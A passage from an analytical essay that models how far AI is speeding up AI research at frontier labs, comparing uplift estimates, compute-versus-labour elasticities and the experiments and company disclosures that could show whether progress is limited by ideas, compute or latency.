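To avoid relying on self-reports, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated the speed-up from the amount of code. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026) calculates that this would make researchers √8, or 2.8, times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. The result barely changes when Kwa varies how well coding can replace the rest of a researcher's work. Kwa's final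 estimate is about 2.5, which allows for AI helping less with the most important code.

Kwa's estimate could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when using AI, though the data were noisy. Correcting for that would cut the estimate to about 2. The estimate could also be too low, because AI now helps with more than code and Anthropic's code output was still rising.

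Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had asked what the fourfold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff would mean if it were true. The figure came from the company's April 2026 documentation for its Mythos Preview model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses this formula:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

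Four times the labour makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms, so AI as a whole would improve 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take about 5.3 times the labour. This figure is lower than Cotra's 10 mainly because it doesn't account for further discoveries getting harder.

Greenblatt thought the fourfold figure was very unlikely and guessed about 1.55 times. If the speed-up were fourfold, Greenblatt's median forecast for an AI that automates coding would drop from 4 years away to 1.3, and for one that matches people at AI research from 5 years to 2.5. Almost all of the change would come from learning that AI was already further along, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's finding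 was a surprise.

Anthropic's documentation had also claimed that doubling the pace of progress would need an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the one observed. Greenblatt found that hard to believe. With equal weights and Greenblatt's two-thirds share for algorithms, the claim would require a σ of about 0.6, in the middle of the range for factories. Anthropic's judgement in April was therefore close to the experimental-science comparison. If its staff really do get 12 times as much done and its progress has doubled, that judgement was too pessimistic, but neither figure is reliable enough to be sure.

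So far, each setting's predicted pace depends more on the uplift than on σ. The figures below assume that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt does, and that experiment compute stays on its earlier trend.

| Labour uplift | Source of the figure | Overall pace at σ = 1 | Overall pace at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Kwa, from the amount of code | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 1.7 | 1.5 |
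| 12 | Slack polls in October | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 120 | Ten times the Slack figure | 7.6 | 3.0 |

At an uplift of 4 or 12, both predictions fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two comparisons give very different predictions only at an uplift of 120, which nobody has reported yet. This difference matters for Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, because the extrapolation assumes that each further gain in labour will keep speeding up progress.

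The weight on labour matters about as much. Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. Even with σ fixed at 1, doubling the overall pace takes 3.7 times as much labour if the exponent is 0.7 and 21 times as much if it is 0.3. A forecaster who doesn't know the weight can't work out σ from the pace.

### More chips for research

All of these calculations assume that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes that assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), a reply to METR dated 28 November. Tadepalli argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips, because extra ideas are of little use without experiments to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth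 in research compute.

In Greenblatt's formula, if AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45 percent. METR credits AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that dividing this 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute. The other 20 percent has other causes.

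Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from incentives rather than measuring it. The argument also assumes that the cost per chip stays the same however many Anthropic uses. If the cost rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, AI's share would go back up to 80 percent. Tadepalli thinks it more likely that METR credited AI with the effect of the extra compute, reasoning that the compute became worth buying only because of AI. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but to forecast a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed, a forecaster needs to know what AI would have achieved without the extra compute.

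The interviews partly support both sides. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another, quoted by Barlark, no longer felt limited by code, only by ideas and compute. When coding takes less time, compute becomes the limit in part of the work, as the experimental-science comparison predicts, but ideas remain a limit too.

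If Tadepalli is right, the doubled pace can't be used to estimate σ, because σ makes no difference when labour and compute grow by the same factor. Making algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would then take only 2.5 to 3 times the labour, which is close to Kwa's estimate. A twelvefold uplift matched by 12 times the compute would have made algorithms improve 12 times as fast, far more than METR found. So the Slack polls and Tadepalli's full adjustment cannot both be right.

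The full adjustment also requires many chips. Kwa puts the growth in compute at threefold a year. If research compute had been growing at that rate, Anthropic would have needed about 7.5 to 9 times as much as a year earlier to be 2.5 to 3 times above the trend. The company could have moved chips from other uses, but a partial adjustment seems more likely.

If the uplift is 2.5 and the extra chips account for the rest of the speed-up, Greenblatt's formula implies that the same AI with an unchanged supply of research chips would have raised the overall pace only about 1.4-fold, much less than a doubling.

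### What the companies report

*AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two leading laboratories made disclosures in the same week of September 2026 showing AI increasingly building the next version of itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on research automation that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

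AI's share of the work is an input, much like the share of research compute that OpenAI spends on coding agents, which rose 100-fold, and it would rise under either comparison. An AI could do 95 percent of a laboratory's research while the laboratory spent most of its time waiting for training runs. Figures on compute allocation would be more useful if they separated the compute used for experiments from the compute used for final training runs and for running the AI systems that do the research. They could show whether Anthropic's research compute rose above its earlier trend, which would settle much of the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli.

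### Limits on what a total can show

A total rate of progress can still be evidence against extreme versions of the experimental-science comparison. Suppose ρ is −0.4, a third of each research cycle is waiting time that nobody can shorten, and experiment compute stays on its earlier trend. Unlimited thinking could then make algorithms improve at most 2.2 times as fast, and AI as a whole 1.8 times. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has already raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. Either Anthropic has reached this limit while people still do much of the research, which is hard to believe, or at least one of the assumptions is too strict. But a true speed-up of 1.3 times, which METR also considers possible, would be well within the limit these assumptions set.

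The total is much weaker evidence for the mathematics-and-software comparison. Anthropic's supply of chips was growing, so nobody has observed what its AI would do with a fixed number of chips. The index mostly measures tasks with clear answers, the kind on which AI improves fastest. The acceleration began about a year ago, too recently for diminishing returns to show up in such noisy data. A direct count of Anthropic's experiments and research chips over that year would help more to show which comparison fits better than a more precise estimate of how fast its models improved.

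## Observations that would tell compute-bound from idea-bound progress

A laboratory could find out what limits its research by giving some teams more chips, giving others more researchers, and comparing their progress. The extra chips should help most if progress is compute-bound, and the extra researchers should help most if it is idea-bound. If progress is latency-bound, neither will help much. Forecasters also need to know how these effects change as AI makes thinking abundant, because what limits a laboratory in 2026 may not limit it after full automation.

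In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that forecasters had already learned most of what they could from theory and existing data, and would now learn more from experiments. They proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each researcher innovates. Cunningham and colleagues would randomly vary the amount of labour as well as compute. Because varying human labour would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead or, cheaper still, asking managers what they would expect to happen.

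### Twice the staff or twice the chips

The survey would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both doubled. The answer for doubling both gives an estimate of λ. Fifty percent more progress corresponds to a λ of about 0.6, and an answer far below 50 percent would suggest that waiting time or duplicated work is the main limit.

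The other two answers show whether people or chips are scarcer today, but a single survey would reveal little about σ. With equal weights and λ at 1, doubling the researchers raises progress by 41 percent if σ is 1 and by 38 percent if ρ is −0.4, and no manager can estimate the effect precisely enough to tell these apart. The predictions differ substantially only once a laboratory has much more cognitive labor than before and the same compute.

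| Amount of thinking | Doubling thinking, σ = 1 | Doubling compute, σ = 1 | Doubling thinking, ρ = −0.4 | Doubling compute, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | +41% | +41% | +38% | +38% |
| 10 times today's | +41% | +41% | +20% | +61% |
| 100 times today's | +41% | +41% | +9% | +80% |

A laboratory should therefore repeat the survey every few months as its AI improves. The answers should stay stable if AI research resembles mathematics and software, but if it resembles experimental science, managers should place increasing value on extra chips and decreasing value on extra researchers. If Anthropic's staff really get 12 times as much done with the same compute, doubling the compute should already help them more than three times as much as doubling the labour.

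Interviews so far show that some researchers worry about compute, but they don't measure how much more progress extra chips would bring. The survey has weaknesses too, since nobody has managed a team that could do a hundred times as much thinking, and a manager who hopes for a bigger chip budget has a reason to exaggerate. Answers about a single team may also overstate the benefit of extra chips, because that team can borrow ideas from colleagues who didn't get more.

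### Random budgets

An experiment could replace these guesses with measurements. The simplest design would assign teams to four groups, one for each combination of normal or increased AI labour and normal or increased compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, extra compute would multiply output by the same factor at both levels of labour. The factor would be larger for teams with extra labour if σ is below 1.

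Small increases in the inputs would not be enough to tell the difference. Suppose output varies between similar teams by a factor of about 1.65, and the laboratory wants an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a ρ of −0.4 from a σ of 1. It would need about 3,400 teams per group if it doubled each input, but only 30 per group if it multiplied each input by ten. Hiring ten times as many people for 60 teams is not feasible, but running ten times as many AI agents may be, and the laboratory could limit the cost of compute by using small models.

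METR's experiment with the fine-tuning script already randomly assigned participants a stronger or weaker model, but it didn't vary their compute. The nanoGPT speedrun would be a convenient setting for varying both, because each test takes little compute and the score is clear. But compute would look unimportant if the agents lacked the skill to use more of it, and results from a small model may not apply to reinforcement learning on a large one.

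A human team with few chips may pick questions that it can answer with small tests. This replaces compute with thought, and the laboratory should count it if the answers also help large models. Also, if every team adopts the best team's method the following week, the differences between the groups disappear.

Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well methods from small runs work in large ones. If the comparison with mathematics and software is right, the best method in a small test should usually remain the best in a large run. If the comparison with experimental science is right, rankings should often reverse, or gains should be too small to notice until the model is large. The results so far are mixed. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but later improvements to the transformer kept roughly the same advantage as scale increased. Henry Josephson, a research manager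 at the University of Chicago's XLab, finds that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate, which supports the comparison with experimental science. However, laboratories with many chips tend to use them for every test, so they may have used more compute than they needed.

Ho and Whitfill also propose a controlled measurement of how much progress comes from data. If most of it does, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. They don't expect experiments to settle the debate, partly because very few organisations can afford a test at frontier scale.

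### Why spending shares measure elasticities

We can learn something about a company's research from how it divides its budget. Suppose a laboratory spends $70 million on experiments and $30 million on thinking. If the last dollar spent on experiments bought more research than the last dollar spent on thinking, the laboratory could get more research for the same money by moving some of it to experiments. A laboratory that minimises its costs keeps shifting money between the two until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research.

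At that point, 1 percent more experiments would cost $700,000 and 1 percent more thinking would cost $300,000. Each extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort, so the experiments would add 7 units for every 3 from the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues define research effort so that 1 percent more of every input gives 1 percent more effort, and they capture any diminishing returns separately in λ. The extra experiments must therefore raise effort by 0.7 percent and the extra thinking by 0.3 percent. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which effort rises when that input alone grows by 1 percent, so the elasticities are 0.7 and 0.3, the same as the inputs' shares of spending.

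Ho and Whitfill used this method for frontier laboratories after November 2022. They estimate that compute made up about two-thirds of research spending, and that each year compute grew about 3.7-fold, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. These figures give an r of about 0.96. If the stock of chips were fixed and σ were 1, only the third of research effort that comes from thinking could grow, and r would drop to about 0.32.

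σ can be estimated from how spending shares change over time, but not from the shares at one moment. When an input gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. Suppose thinking starts at 30 percent of spending and becomes ten times cheaper relative to experiments. Its share falls to 18 percent if σ is about 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), stays at 30 percent if σ is 1, and rises to 58 percent if σ is 1.5. In all three cases, the laboratory uses at least five times as much thinking per experiment as before, so greater use of AI is not evidence for either comparison.

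The relevant price is per unit of useful work, not per token. A better model can do the same work more cheaply at the same price per token because it needs fewer attempts. The price of work also depends on serving costs. OpenAI describes changes to its model-serving software that get more output from the same hardware, including several that GPT-5.6 Sol made autonomously.

How a company divides its chips is informative even when it can't buy as many as it wants, a case where the method seems to fail. A chip-hour can go to an AI researcher or to an experiment, and a sensible company adjusts the division until the last hour is equally valuable in both. Cunningham and colleagues add that even a company that doesn't minimise its costs reveals what it believes about its inputs. Those beliefs could be wrong, especially while AI is changing quickly.

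### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of that model family, reports that coding inference's share of research compute grew 100-fold in six months. The mathematics-and-software comparison predicts a rising share for AI labour if σ is above 1, but this rise is too big for cheaper AI alone to explain. If AI labour had become ten times cheaper relative to experiments, a 100-fold rise would imply a σ of about 3. If it had become three times cheaper, σ would have to be above 5. The highest of Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates is about 2.6.

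Early adoption is a better explanation. Until a model can do a task, a laboratory has no reason to pay to use it for that task at any price. Once it can, spending rises from almost nothing, even if σ is far below 1. The share will become more informative once researchers use agents for nearly everything the agents can do.

This figure is hard to reconcile with the growth in OpenAI's internal use of agentic tokens, which was only about 22-fold in the same six months, according to the announcement. The 22-fold figure may cover the whole company, since OpenAI also mentions growing use in sales, marketing and finance. Newer models may need more compute per token, or the company may have moved some work onto chips that it counts as research compute. OpenAI cautions that adoption figures alone don't measure research progress.

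AI labour also replaces people, whose salaries aren't counted in research compute. Suppose a laboratory spends $33 million on staff, $1 million on AI labour and $66 million on experiments, and later spends $20 million, $10 million and $70 million. AI labour's share of total spending has risen tenfold, but the share spent on all thinking, by staff and AI, has fallen from 34 to 30 percent. If thinking became cheaper, this fall would point to a σ below 1, even though the rise in AI labour's share seems to suggest a σ above 1.

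The estimate of r also depends on coding inference's share of research spending, which is unknown. Suppose coding inference grew 100-fold in six months while everything else grew at their assumed rate of tripling each year. If coding inference averaged 1 percent of research spending, r would fall only from 1 to about 0.93. If it averaged 10 percent, r would fall to about 0.57, because research effort would have grown much faster than the original calculation assumed. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on coding inference is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

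Their model also allows a more direct test of the feedback loop, based on AI labour's share of research spending, which companies could easily publish. In the model, the response of research effort to one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index equals that share multiplied by a factor γ (gamma), which describes how well a better AI replaces a larger number of AIs. Estimates based on 2023 research put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point is worth about as much as 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. With r at 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires a response of about 0.15. To reach that, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on AI labour if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15. With r at 2.1, between a quarter and a half would be enough. These thresholds depend on old and roughly matched estimates of γ.

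### Laboratories with few chips

If progress is idea-bound, a good team with few chips should discover nearly as many useful methods as a good team with many. If it is compute-bound, the team with few chips should mostly copy methods discovered elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether advances come mainly from laboratories with a lot of compute or from the same few people wherever they work.

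Chinese developers are an obvious group to study because US export controls restrict their access to chips for reasons unrelated to the quality of their researchers. Epoch AI mentions the puzzle of how DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. In 2024 DeepSeek also introduced a new method, group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that saves memory and computing by doing without the second network that earlier methods used to estimate expected rewards. Other developers soon adopted it. A shortage of chips may well push researchers towards ideas like this.

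Catching up is much easier than leading, though, because a follower can copy what works and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. DeepSeek's speed is therefore only weak evidence that a laboratory with few chips could have discovered the approach itself. Counting the methods that richer laboratories adopt from those with few chips would be more informative, but the leading companies rarely disclose what they use.

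The predictions are also too close together for a rough comparison to distinguish them. If one laboratory has the same staff as another but a tenth of the chips, it should progress at 32 percent of the other's pace if σ is 1, and at 24 percent if ρ is −0.4. Even with a hundredth of the chips, the figures are 10 and 4 percent. Nobody can measure two companies' research that accurately while also allowing for differences in staff, data and chips rented abroad.

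Studying a sudden change in one laboratory's compute supply avoids some of these problems. If a new data centre doubles the laboratory's research compute while its staff stays the same, a compute-bound laboratory should speed up within months and an idea-bound one should barely change. Unplanned events, such as a late delivery of chips or a long power failure, are the most useful because companies can't prepare for them. Before a planned opening, a company can hire people and save up experiments, and afterwards it may give the new chips to customers.

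Tadepalli's argument about Anthropic raises the further difficulty that a company may add research chips because AI has already made its researchers more productive.

### A slowdown in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the case in which research is entirely compute-bound, using the usual growth equation with experiment compute as the only research input. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes with 50% success, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In this case, if total research and training compute grew at half its earlier rate, the time horizon would take 14 months to double.

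OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, the model forecasts that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, because under it extra thinking has no effect. Their forecast is useful mainly as a clear prediction from the extreme form of the experimental-science comparison. An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. If r is 1, labour and compute have equal weight, and both had been growing at the same rate, halving the growth of compute alone raises the doubling time to about 11 months instead of 14. If AI also tripled the growth rate of labour, the doubling time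 would fall to about six months even with slower compute growth.

Past data can't separate compute-bound from idea-bound progress well, because staff and compute both grew quickly. Whitfill and colleagues tested how capability responds to training compute, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, time horizons rose in roughly the straight line they expected on logarithmic scales, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. This supports their formula for training, but it isn't evidence about whether ideas or experiments limit research.

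Anthropic's acceleration is already a partial test of whether progress is compute-bound. In a purely compute-bound model, the pace of progress can't double unless compute starts growing faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so the model fits the acceleration only if research compute started growing faster, as Tadepalli suspects.

When compute growth slows, forecasters should track algorithmic efficiency as well as capability, because slower growth in training compute holds back capability even if research is idea-bound. Efficiency gains should slow in proportion to experiment compute if research is compute-bound, and continue at the same pace if it is idea-bound. A compute slowdown caused by falling revenue would be harder to interpret, because companies would probably also hire fewer people. Any effect on efficiency would take time to appear, since new methods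 have to be used in training before they reach a released model.

### The time from an idea to a released model

Records of how time is spent can separate compute-bound from latency-bound progress, which spending data can't do. In the 30-day research cycle with 20 days of work and 10 days of waiting, the wait might be seven days queueing for chips and three running the test, or one day queueing and nine running. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the cycle takes 12 days in either case. Adding enough chips to remove the queue would then cut it to five days in the first case, but only to 11 in the second.

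A laboratory could record when a researcher proposes an idea, finishes the code, submits the test and gets the result, and when the idea goes into a released model. If progress is idea-bound, the total time from proposal to release should shrink as uplift rises. If it is compute-bound, queues should grow, because researchers produce tests faster than the chips can run them. If it is latency-bound, queues should stay short while running time takes up a growing share of the total.

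Waits for a computing cluster can grow sharply as it nears full use. In the simplest queueing model, with tests arriving at random and lasting one day on average, the average wait is four days when the cluster is busy 80 percent of the time, nine days at 90 percent and 19 days at 95 percent. A rise of less than a fifth in the number of tests could therefore lengthen the average wait from four days to 19. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they now try far more ideas, so their queues should have grown unless the supply of chips kept up.

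The queue for chips can be short even when chips are scarce, because researchers may never submit their weaker ideas, or a company may give each team a fixed quota instead of using a queue. Counting the ideas that people wrote up but never tested would be a useful check. Average cycle times can also mislead. If AI makes small tests more popular, the average falls even though each kind of test takes as long as before, so a laboratory should compare tests of the same kind and size.

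There is little public evidence on timing. The Allen Institute's 36-hour learning-rate test shows how long one step took to run, but not how long researchers usually wait for chips. The time between model releases is a poor substitute for direct timing data because it also depends on competition and safety testing.

### What companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track how much AI research is done by AI, how fast AI progresses, and whether people can still oversee the work. Several overlap with the data that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish.

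| Data | Who asks for it | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of algorithmic efficiency, and so r |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Chan and colleagues | Growth of algorithmic efficiency, and so r |
| Number of researchers, by seniority | Both | Growth of human labour |
| Compute for experiments, final runs and internal inference | Both | Spending shares, and over time σ |
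| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of research effort |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes | Cunningham and colleagues | Transfer across scale |
| Trials that measure how much a better model helps researchers | Cunningham and colleagues | Response of research effort to capability |
| How researchers divide their time | Chan and colleagues | Which work AI has taken over |

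Chan and colleagues also propose tracking compute's share of all research spending, which companies could calculate from their existing accounts. This share is a reasonable measure of automation, but it can't distinguish compute-bound from idea-bound progress because it rises both when AI labour replaces people and when experiments become scarcer. In the example with three kinds of spending, it would rise from 67 to 80 percent while the share spent on thinking fell. Companies would have to count compute for AI labour and compute for experiments separately.

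Neither list includes queue times. The closest metric is how researchers spend their time, which software would measure by classifying what they do on their screens. This would show how long researchers spend monitoring experiments, but not how long an experiment waits in a queue while they work on something else.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the effort of collecting the data. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as fairly easy to collect but highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. Publishing only growth rates would also protect companies, but OpenAI's hundredfold figure is hard to interpret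 because it came without an absolute level.

Anthropic has its own reason to collect such data, because applying its safety policy requires separating the effect of AI from that of extra research chips. Cotra reports that the policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing research and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it may reach the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

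Even complete data on automation could give little warning of a speedup. Chan and colleagues point out that if a single human task, such as setting the direction, still limited overall progress, automating it might speed progress up enormously but barely change the metrics.

### Which observations to get first

The ranking below is based on both how well each observation distinguishes between the possible limits on progress and how soon someone could make it. The time estimates are rough and assume that companies cooperate.

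| Rank | Observation | How well it discriminates | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queue, running and working times for tests of the same kind | Very well between compute-bound and latency-bound | Weeks, from existing records |
| 2 | Tenfold random changes in AI labour and compute | Very well, for the tasks in the experiment | Months on small models, a year or more on large ones |
| 3 | Spending on staff, AI labour and experiments, with levels | Well, once adoption settles down | Months for past years, one to two years for a clear trend |
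| 4 | The same methods tested at several model sizes | Well for transfer across scale, indirectly for σ | Months, but longer at frontier scale |
| 5 | Repeated survey of research managers | Poorly at first, better as AI labour grows | Weeks for the first answers, a year or more for a trend |
| 6 | Unplanned change in one laboratory's compute | Fairly well, if staff and plans stay the same | Several months after such an event |
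| 7 | Slowdown in the growth of compute | Very well, if AI labour keeps growing | Perhaps 2028 or later |
| 8 | Laboratories with few chips against those with many | Poorly, because of copying and other differences | Now |
| 9 | Growth in AI's share of research compute, without levels | Very poorly | Now |
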